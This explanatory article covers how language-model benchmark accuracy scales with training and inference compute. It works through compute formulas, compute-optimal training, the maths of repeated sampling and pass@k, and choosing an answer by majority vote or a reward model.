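# Benchmark accuracy as a joint function of training compute and inference compute in language models

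## Training compute, inference compute and the accuracy they produce

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Accuracy tends to rise with both training compute and inference compute. Training compute is the computation used to build the model, once, before anyone uses it. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation the finished model uses to answer each question. Each can partly substitute for the other. For example, a model trained with less compute sometimes matches a better one if it uses more compute per question. How far this works depends on the task, the model and how the extra compute is used.

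### What the two budgets count

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a token in Meta's openly available Llama 3 models averages 3.94 characters of English, so 1,000 tokens are about 700 words. A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts.

To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through its layers, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Each of those is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model with N parameters therefore spends about 2N FLOP per token. Training costs more, because after each prediction a backward pass has to work out how every parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, since, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) spells out, it computes gradients with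 respect to both the weights and the inputs. That makes 6N per training token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the same estimate, and it is still the standard one. With D training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute per question ≈ 2 × N × tokens per answer × number of answers

The formulas give these results for the three sizes of Llama 3, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens (15.6 trillion for the largest).

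| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | One answer of 1,000 tokens | 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Training uses far more compute than answering a single question. Even at 100 long answers per question, the 8-billion-parameter model would have to answer 45 million questions before inference used as much compute as training. Over a model's whole working life, however, inference can use more. A training token takes three times as much compute as a generated one, so inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, whatever its size. For Llama 3 that is about 45 trillion tokens.

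Both formulas are approximations that leave out the compute used by attention, the step in which each token draws on the ones before it. That compute grows with the length of the text. The expression in *CWM* and the published dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter model imply that attention adds about 16% to the compute for a 10,000-token answer and doubles it at around 60,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token.

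The 6ND formula also covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is the usual way to make a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought (step-by-step working) before it answers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until techniques for reasoning models arrived around September 2024. Leaving out post-training therefore caused little error in compute estimates before then, but it can cause much more for a recent reasoning model.

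### Model size enters both budgets

N appears in both formulas, so a developer who chooses a model's size also determines how much compute each token will require at inference. With training compute fixed, the developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. They fitted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as

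L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for too little training data. Minimising L with 6ND held constant gives a rule in which parameters and tokens grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should rise about 3.2-fold. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

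Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also needed only a quarter of the compute per token to run. People now call its ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter Chinchilla-optimal.

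"Optimal" here means the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting inference. A developer who expects heavy use has good reason to overtrain, or train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Meta (2024) put the Chinchilla-optimal amount for that size at about 200 billion tokens, and found that the model was still improving log-linearly (by equal amounts each time the data was multiplied by the same factor) at 15 trillion. Meta acknowledged that a larger model could have matched it with less training compute, but the larger model would have needed more compute to run.

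Training a smaller model on more data can save a lot of compute. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to process 10¹³ tokens at inference. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data cuts total training and inference compute by 28%. More recently, the essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, estimated that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. It cites reinforcement learning as well as deployment as reasons, since both require the model to generate a lot of text.

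After training, there are three ways to use more compute on a question: run a larger model, let the model write a longer answer, or sample more answers. These can give different results for the same compute, so an inference compute figure means little without the method used. One 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes as much compute as 8,750 tokens from the 8-billion-parameter one, which could be a single long chain of thought or almost nine short attempts. A larger model has to be trained first, and someone has to pay for that. A longer answer helps only if the model does something useful with the extra tokens. Sampling more answers requires a way to choose among them, unless a question counts as solved when any of k answers is right, a measure called coverage or pass@k.

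### What a single axis leaves out

Epoch AI plotted accuracy against training compute alone for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. People with PhDs in the relevant field score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models in Epoch's data did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they failed to follow the answer format. Above that point, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points for each tenfold increase, with more noise.

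Accuracy does rise with training compute, but individual models can fall far from the trend. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times as much. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4 would have scored about 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but it scored 9 points lower. Errors in the compute estimates may explain part of the gap. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's compute, and Epoch's 90% interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates vary even for an open model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the 6ND formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a calculation from chip-hours gives 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a twofold error in compute would change the predicted score by less than 4 points, so most of the scatter must have other causes. Epoch points to better training methods and data, which let newer models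 beat older ones at equal compute.

Reasoning models are harder to place on the chart. Epoch left out OpenAI's o1, which was among the best performers at the time, because it had no estimate of o1's training compute. Even an estimate would not have given o1 a single point, because a reasoning model's accuracy depends on how long it reasons, as OpenAI's own o1 chart showed. One trained model can therefore produce a range of scores, which form a vertical line when plotted against training compute.

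Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the advantage of reasoning in terms of training compute. It estimates that GPT-4o, an ordinary model, would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA, MATH and a set of mock competition problems. Elsewhere, Epoch describes the tenfold figure as a rough estimate from limited data that varies by benchmark. The figure also combines the effects of o1's extra reinforcement learning and its longer answers. Comparing models released over time does not separate these effects either, because heavier reinforcement learning, chains of thought and more inference compute all spread within the same few months, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*.

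By 2025, ranking models by training compute alone could give the wrong order even for two models from the same company. GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on coding, search and many other useful tasks, though Epoch estimates that it probably used less training compute. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

### The accuracy surface

The accuracy surface plots accuracy as height above two separate axes, training compute and inference compute. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications of compute. The surface is meaningful only if the recipe stays fixed, with the same kind of data and training method, the same benchmark, and the same way of using compute at inference. Changing the recipe moves the whole surface, as happened between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2.

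Almost every published chart is a slice through such a surface. Varying the length or number of a single trained model's answers gives a slice along the inference axis. Epoch's GPQA chart is meant to be a slice along the training axis, but it holds inference compute only loosely constant because the models differ in size and in how much they write. A horizontal slice gives an iso-accuracy curve, like a contour line on a map, which shows all the combinations of training and inference compute that reach a given accuracy, such as 60%. Moving along that curve trades one kind of compute for the other, and the exchange rate is the factor by which inference compute must increase to make up for a given cut in training compute.

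Researchers rarely publish a full surface, because each point along the training axis requires training another model. They usually publish a set of curves that plot accuracy against inference compute, with one curve per model. The horizontal distance between two curves is the exchange rate between training and inference compute.

Suppose a weak model scores 30% at some starting inference budget and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute. A strong model, with ten times the training compute, starts at 50% and gains accuracy at the same rate. The weak model needs 100 times the starting budget to reach 50%, which the strong model scores at the starting budget. To reach 60%, the weak model needs 1,000 times the starting budget and the strong model needs 10 times, so the ratio is still 100. The ratio stays constant because both models gain the same number of points per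 tenfold increase. More generally, if accuracy depends only on the sum α log(training) + β log(inference), a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^(α/β) times as much inference compute to match the same accuracy. Here α is 20 points and β is 10, so the factor is 10². On logarithmic axes, the iso-accuracy curves are straight parallel lines.

The gap between the curves can also widen as inference compute increases. For example, the weak model might start at 30% and gain 5 points per tenfold increase, while the strong one starts at 40% and gains 15. The weak model still needs 100 times the compute to match the strong model's initial 40%. To reach 55%, the weak model needs five tenfold increases and the strong model needs one, a difference of a factor of 10,000. Training makes inference compute more productive here, so the higher the target accuracy, the more inference compute it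 takes to make up for less training.

Accuracy may also stop rising as inference compute increases. If the weak model levels off at 50%, no amount of inference compute gets it to 55%, and on the map the 55% contour turns straight up along the inference axis before it reaches that model. There is no exchange rate between training and inference compute at that accuracy, because reaching it requires more training or a better way of using inference. A plateau is easy to miss if the chart ends before the curve flattens.

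### Accuracy is bounded, so the lines must bend

All of these examples used straight lines, which can describe accuracy only over a limited range of compute. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 51% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's data. If accuracy rose 12 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, four more increases would bring it to 99%, and a fifth would take it past 100%. Models too weak for the questions score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. Between this floor and the 100% ceiling, accuracy follows some kind of S-curve, and only the middle of the curve is close to log-linear.

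Meta's researchers used this S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in their forecasts for Llama 3. They trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and fitted a linear relation between training compute and the log-likelihood that a model assigns to the correct answer, which is a finer measure than right or wrong. They then fitted a sigmoid from log-likelihood to accuracy, adding older Llama 2 models to fill in the upper part. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, this method extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the score of the 405-billion-parameter model.

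A tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points near the floor or ceiling of a benchmark than in the middle. If accuracy follows a logistic S-curve with a floor c and a ceiling of 100%, the slope at accuracy a is proportional to (a − c)(1 − a). Suppose c is 25% and accuracy rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at the steepest point, 62.5%. The rate is then 3 points at 30%, 5.5 at 90% and 2.4 at 96%. The top scores on GPQA Diamond are now in the flat upper part of the curve. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven questions wrong, and the evaluation company Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. Two strong models with almost equal scores on GPQA Diamond can be far apart on a harder benchmark.

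Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a similar pattern for inference: extra compute helps little when a model is too weak, helps most when it is competent, and helps little again once it solves most questions. The description is qualitative, with no fitted numbers. An S-curve in accuracy would produce this pattern even if the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute never changed.

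The same is true of curves that spread apart. On the S-curve above, a model at 30% accuracy gains 3 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and a model at 62.5% gains 12, so their curves seem to spread apart even though both models follow the same S-curve from different starting points. Comparing steepness at equal inference compute will therefore suggest that training makes inference more productive, when it may not. It is safer to measure the horizontal gap between the curves at several accuracies. If training does make inference more productive, the gap widens as accuracy rises.

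## Repeated sampling and the growth of coverage

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to ask a model the same question many times. The answers differ because the model samples each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Near temperature zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so more samples add almost nothing. At higher temperatures, a model that usually gets a question wrong may occasionally get it right. Coverage, or pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of the k sampled answers is correct.

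Coverage does not account for the difficulty of picking a correct answer from the k samples. A proof checker or software tests can do this automatically, but without such a tool, the accuracy of the chosen answers is much lower than coverage.

### Measuring pass@k

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

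pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p of solving a question on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over its questions. Coverage grows with k only because the model gets more attempts, since p stays the same.

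Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers and count the c correct ones. Simply using c/n in place of p gives results that are too low on average. The standard formula, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021 with the coding benchmark HumanEval, removes this bias:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 5 of 100 answers are right, the formula gives a pass@10 of 41.6%, while 1 − (1 − p)^10 with p = 5% gives 40.1%. The formula works only for k up to n, so a researcher who wants coverage at 10,000 samples has to draw at least that many per question or forecast it.

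### From one sample to 10,000

DeepMind's AlphaCode had already used repeated sampling in programming contests, where it kept improving up to a million samples per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied the method systematically on five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite).

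On the first four tasks, two Llama 3 models generated 10,000 answers per question, with 128 to 140 questions per task. Each attempt at a SWE-bench Lite issue requires a whole session of reading and editing code, so the team ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2 only 250 times per issue. They then ran the MATH and CodeContests tests on more models, including Google's Gemma and the eight Pythia models. The full set of models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

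| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of the issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved far fewer with one attempt but considerably more with 250. Its coverage grew close to log-linearly, rising by about 20 points per tenfold increase in samples up to five attempts, where it reached 29.6%, and by about 16 points per tenfold increase after that.

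This growth is much slower than the formula for a single question would suggest. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would cover 58% of them, but the model needed 250 attempts to reach 56%. It solves some issues within a few attempts, while others have success rates so low that hundreds of attempts may not be enough.

The Pythia models' failure on CodeContests is the clearest limit in the data. Each model made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 problems, 1.4 million in total, without a single success. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Whatever the cause, this much inference compute did not make up for it.

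Large sample counts also magnify errors in grading. If a test suite wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, then 1,000 bad answers have a 63% chance of including at least one that passes. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results on the same code. They ran those tests 11 times and used the majority result, and they found a similar trend when they left those issues out. Tests can also reject correct answers. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

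GSM8K and MATH are graded only on the final answer, so a model can score by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct GSM8K answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and judged over 90% of them valid. This suggests that few of Llama's correct answers were lucky, but it is much weaker evidence about Pythia-160M on MATH, because that far smaller model had 10,000 attempts to guess a short answer.

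Guessing makes coverage almost meaningless on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, random guessing would give a pass@10 of 94%.

### A formula for the curve

Brown and colleagues fitted the coverage curves with

coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

where a and b are both negative. At one sample, coverage is exp(a). As k grows, kᵇ shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. The curve can look almost straight on a logarithmic axis for several orders of magnitude, but unlike a straight line it never passes the ceiling.

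A curve of this form and a log-linear line are hard to tell apart on the SWE-bench Lite figures. When both are drawn through the first and last points, the curve has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21 and gives 27% at five attempts, while the line gives 28%. The measured value was 29.6%. The difference appears only far outside the data. At 250,000 attempts, the line would reach 106% and the curve 87%.

The formula fits most of the tasks and models closely, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge it is less exact than the scaling laws for training. The worst fit they point out is for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on formal proofs. The formula cannot describe Pythia's zero coverage on CodeContests, because it never gives zero. It also implies that enough attempts will solve every question, which is false if the answer key is wrong. One of the 128 GSM8K questions has an incorrect reference answer, and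 it was the only one on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama never matched the reference answer in 10,000 attempts.

### Models from one family

Within a family, the coverage curves of small and large models look like one S-curve shifted sideways. Brown and colleagues checked this by sliding every curve left until its value at one sample matched the highest one-sample score in the family, and the aligned curves had similar shapes. Going from 20% to 40% coverage, for example, takes about the same multiple of samples for every model in the family, even if one model needs 1,000 times as many samples as another to reach 20%.

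On the accuracy surface, this is the case of parallel contours, in which a single exchange rate holds at every level of coverage.

A larger model uses more compute per token, so comparing sample counts alone overstates how much more inference compute a smaller model needs. Suppose a small model needs 100 times as many samples as a model with ten times its parameters. If their answers are the same length, the small model needs only ten times as much inference compute. Correcting for model size is a constant factor, so the contours stay parallel, but the model that needs fewer samples can turn out to need more compute. Brown and colleagues found that the smaller Llama gave more coverage per FLOP on some tasks and the larger one on others.

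If training multiplies every question's success rate by the same factor m, and the rates stay small, the coverage curve shifts sideways, because k samples from the better model give about the same coverage as m × k samples from the weaker one. For the curves to keep their shape, training would have to raise success rates on hard and easy questions by roughly the same factor, and there is no general reason to expect that. The evidence for a sideways shift is a visual comparison of curves for three families on two tasks, without a measure of how closely they match. It does not extend across families, since no shift can turn Pythia's flat line on CodeContests into Gemma's rising one.

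### Why the average follows a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed a puzzle in these results. Taking the logarithm of the fitted formula, and writing it with positive constants, gives

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

When coverage is close to 1, −log(coverage) almost equals the share of questions still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k. If b is 0.3, doubling the samples reduces the unsolved share by 19%, whether from 100 to 200 samples or from 1,000 to 2,000.

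For a single question, by contrast, the chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 5%, the chance of remaining unsolved is 0.6% after 100 attempts and 0.0035% after 200. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed in the Pythia results on 128 MATH questions that each question's failure rate fell exponentially while the average over the questions followed a power law.

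The explanation is the spread of difficulty. Take three questions that a model solves at rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 per attempt:

| Samples | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.005 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 4.9% | 48.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 39.4% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

With each tenfold increase in samples, coverage of one more question makes most of its rise from near 0 to 100%. Average coverage rises by 30 points, then 31, then 20 as it approaches 100%. Average coverage grows steadily because the questions are evenly spaced in difficulty, although no single question's coverage grows log-linearly over the whole range.

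With only three questions, the growth ends once the hardest one falls. For a power law to continue, there must always be some harder questions left, in the right proportion. Let f(p) be the density of one-attempt success rates across the benchmark, so that f is high where many questions have similar rates. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for a positive constant b,

f(p) ≈ C × pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches 0

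if and only if

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ as k becomes large

where C is a constant and Γ, the gamma function, is also just a number once b is fixed. (The "only if" half needs some mild conditions on f.) In words, coverage follows a power law exactly when the density of very hard questions follows a power law in their success rates, and the exponent of one gives the exponent of the other.

After k attempts, a model has probably solved the questions whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and probably not those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of questions with p below 1/k. If the density f(p) is C × pᵇ⁻¹, that share is proportional to k⁻ᵇ. The exact unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over f(p). For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, and substituting x = kp gives an unsolved share of approximately C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ.

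A smaller exponent b means a heavier tail of questions with success rates near zero. If success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share after k samples is 1/(k + 1), so taking ten times as many samples leaves about a tenth as many questions unsolved. If b = 0.3, very hard questions are much more common, and taking ten times as many samples only halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Pythia models' success rates on MATH are concentrated near zero in the way the theorem requires.

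A real benchmark has a finite number of questions, so it has a hardest one, and the power law can hold only over a limited range of sample counts. If the hardest question has a success rate above zero, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially, as in the three-question example. If some questions have a success rate of exactly zero, coverage levels off below 100%.

The reason benchmarks have such a tail is less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include questions with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that show neat power laws. Whatever the reason, the slope of a coverage curve depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Removing the hardest questions from a benchmark would make repeated sampling look more effective, with no change to the model. This dependence also complicates attempts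 to write one law for training and sampling, such as the one in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), which adds a power-law term in k to a training law.

### Forecasting coverage from fewer samples

The theory suggests that coverage can be predicted with less compute by estimating how difficulty is distributed, then calculating the coverage that more samples would give. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known exponent. Compared with fitting a straight line to the logarithms, their method had about a tenth of the relative error, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute for the same error.

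Some of the same researchers later found problems with both methods in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025). Line fitting treats estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on as separate observations, although they all come from the same answers. The estimates also differ in precision, and the start of a curve may not follow the power law that holds later. Schaeffer and colleagues' method sorts questions into bins by measured success rate in a way that exaggerates the number of very hard questions, and its forecasts for large k were consistently too low.

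Kazdan and colleagues instead work directly with the counts of successes and attempts. They assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, and choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution. No successes in 50 attempts is then evidence that p is small, but it does not force the estimate to zero.

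They also give each new attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. They do this because easy questions provide little information about coverage at large k. A question with a success rate of 25% or 75% is virtually certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts, but the chance is much lower at a rate of 0.01% than at 0.1%.

The tests used MATH and CodeContests, with 10,000 samples per question to establish the true curve. Using a total of 10,000 samples across the whole benchmark, Kazdan and colleagues forecast coverage for up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than the older methods did. Line fitting sometimes predicted coverage above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate the new sampling rule's effect on the real data, but it helped a great deal on synthetic benchmarks with many easy questions and a few very hard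 ones.

These forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the tail. Under a beta distribution, coverage always approaches 100% as attempts increase, so the fit cannot show that some questions are impossible. The method also requires independent attempts, so it does not apply to systems that learn from earlier failures. Even 10,000 samples per question are too few to measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, so forecasts for millions of attempts remain untested.

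### Repeated sampling with reasoning models

The models Brown and colleagues tested mostly wrote short answers. Reasoning models write much longer ones and start from higher scores, but their coverage still grows with repeated sampling. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 configurations of open models on 120 competition mathematics problems, with 80 answers to each. Median coverage rose from 56.5% to 82.1%, or about 13 points per tenfold increase in samples. The median configuration solved only 15% of the problems on all 80 attempts.

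On a newer set of 186 problems, they ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long it thinks. With 80 attempts per problem, the low setting covered 135 problems, medium 171 and high 174. Eighty attempts per problem were not enough to make up for the low setting's shorter reasoning, but they left little difference between medium and high. Higher effort also uses more compute per attempt because it produces longer answers. About 16% of the high-effort answers reached the 81,920-token limit.

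Hariri and colleagues also gave the high-effort version 80 attempts at each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. Average accuracy was 45% and coverage was 82%, so the model failed about 650 questions on every attempt. Many SuperGPQA questions have ten options, and random guessing among ten would almost always find the right one within 80 attempts. The model must therefore have kept repeating the same wrong answers on those 650 questions. Because guessing can also raise coverage, the 82% figure is not evidence that the model could work out 82% of the questions.

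FrontierMath is a better test of whether coverage keeps rising, because its mathematics problems are very hard and their answers are difficult to guess. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on 290 problems. Coverage rose from 29% to 46%, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before: 5.4 points, then 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5. A curve of the form Brown and colleagues used, fitted to the results for one and two runs, would have predicted 56% at 32 runs. Kazdan and colleagues describe this danger of extrapolating from the start of a curve.

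Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. It ran the model 100 more times on each of ten unsolved problems, and every attempt failed. This makes it unlikely that a large share of the unsolved problems needed only somewhat more attempts, but it cannot establish a ceiling. After 132 failures, a success rate of 2% is still plausible for any one problem. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise warns that in coverage measurements generally, a success that nobody has observed may be rare rather than impossible.

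According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the newer GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the same 290 problems, slightly more than Epoch had expected GPT-5 to solve with any number of attempts. Some of this gain may come from inference compute rather than training, since OpenAI's Pro models use more inference compute per question.

All of these experiments gave a model more compute as the number of attempts grew. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones. The models could submit several answers within an attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. The averages for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at the largest budget on each benchmark, were:

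| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten attempts sharing the budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the budget helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools. On tasks that require many steps with software, ten attempts overtook one only when the total budget reached millions of tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to finish. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one, though that result rests on only 12 problems.

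Post-training can also change the shape of the curve. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, study a pattern that several earlier teams had reported, in which training a model to reason raises its score on one attempt but lowers its coverage at large k. The original model needs more samples than the trained one to reach coverage below the point where their curves cross, and fewer to reach coverage above it. No single exchange rate can describe this change, unlike the sideways shift within Brown and colleagues' families.

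Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss of coverage to training examples that show one of several possible solution paths without any reason for the choice. They fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in code. Coverage at large k rose and then dropped sharply during training when each problem appeared in only one style, but stayed nearly stable when each problem appeared in both. Forcing more variety in the first few tokens of an answer recovered some of the lost coverage without retraining.

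## Choosing one answer and dividing the budget among questions

Coverage gives credit if any sampled answer is right, but a benchmark normally grades only the one answer the system returns, so accuracy cannot exceed coverage. The two are equal only with a perfect verifier, which always picks a correct answer if one was sampled. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference the generation-verification gap.

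Brown and colleagues measured this gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. When they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, using a hundred times more inference compute, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried three ways of choosing a final answer without the answer key. All three levelled off at around 100 samples, and the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap therefore grew from 42 points to 57.

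### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. It requires no second model and adds almost no compute, but a program must be able to compare the answers, as it can with numbers or option letters, so the method is of little use for essays.

With more samples, the vote converges on whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, each with one plausible wrong answer, and the model answers the first correctly 90% of the time and the second 45% of the time.

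| Samples | Vote correct, first question | Vote correct, second question | Average accuracy | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 70% | 97% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% | 100% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |

Accuracy rises at first because the vote quickly settles on the right answer to the easy question. It then falls as the vote settles on the wrong answer to the hard one. Accuracy approaches 50%, the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. In a review of inference methods in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note that voting can lower accuracy on hard tasks and that accuracy may not rise steadily when difficulty is mixed.

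In this example, a small gain from training can also raise accuracy more than any number of extra votes could. If better training raised the model's success rate on the second question from 45% to 55%, 101 votes would give the right answer 84% of the time instead of 16%.

*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer that would win with infinitely many votes as the target and approximates it with 64 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 82.5% accuracy once its votes matched that target, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 69.7%. More votes would help little on the remaining questions, because the model's most frequent answer to most of them is wrong.

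### Scoring answers with a reward model

In best-of-N selection, a second model, called a reward model, scores each of the N answers to a question, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This can select a correct answer even if it appears only once. A common variant is a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all the samples that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

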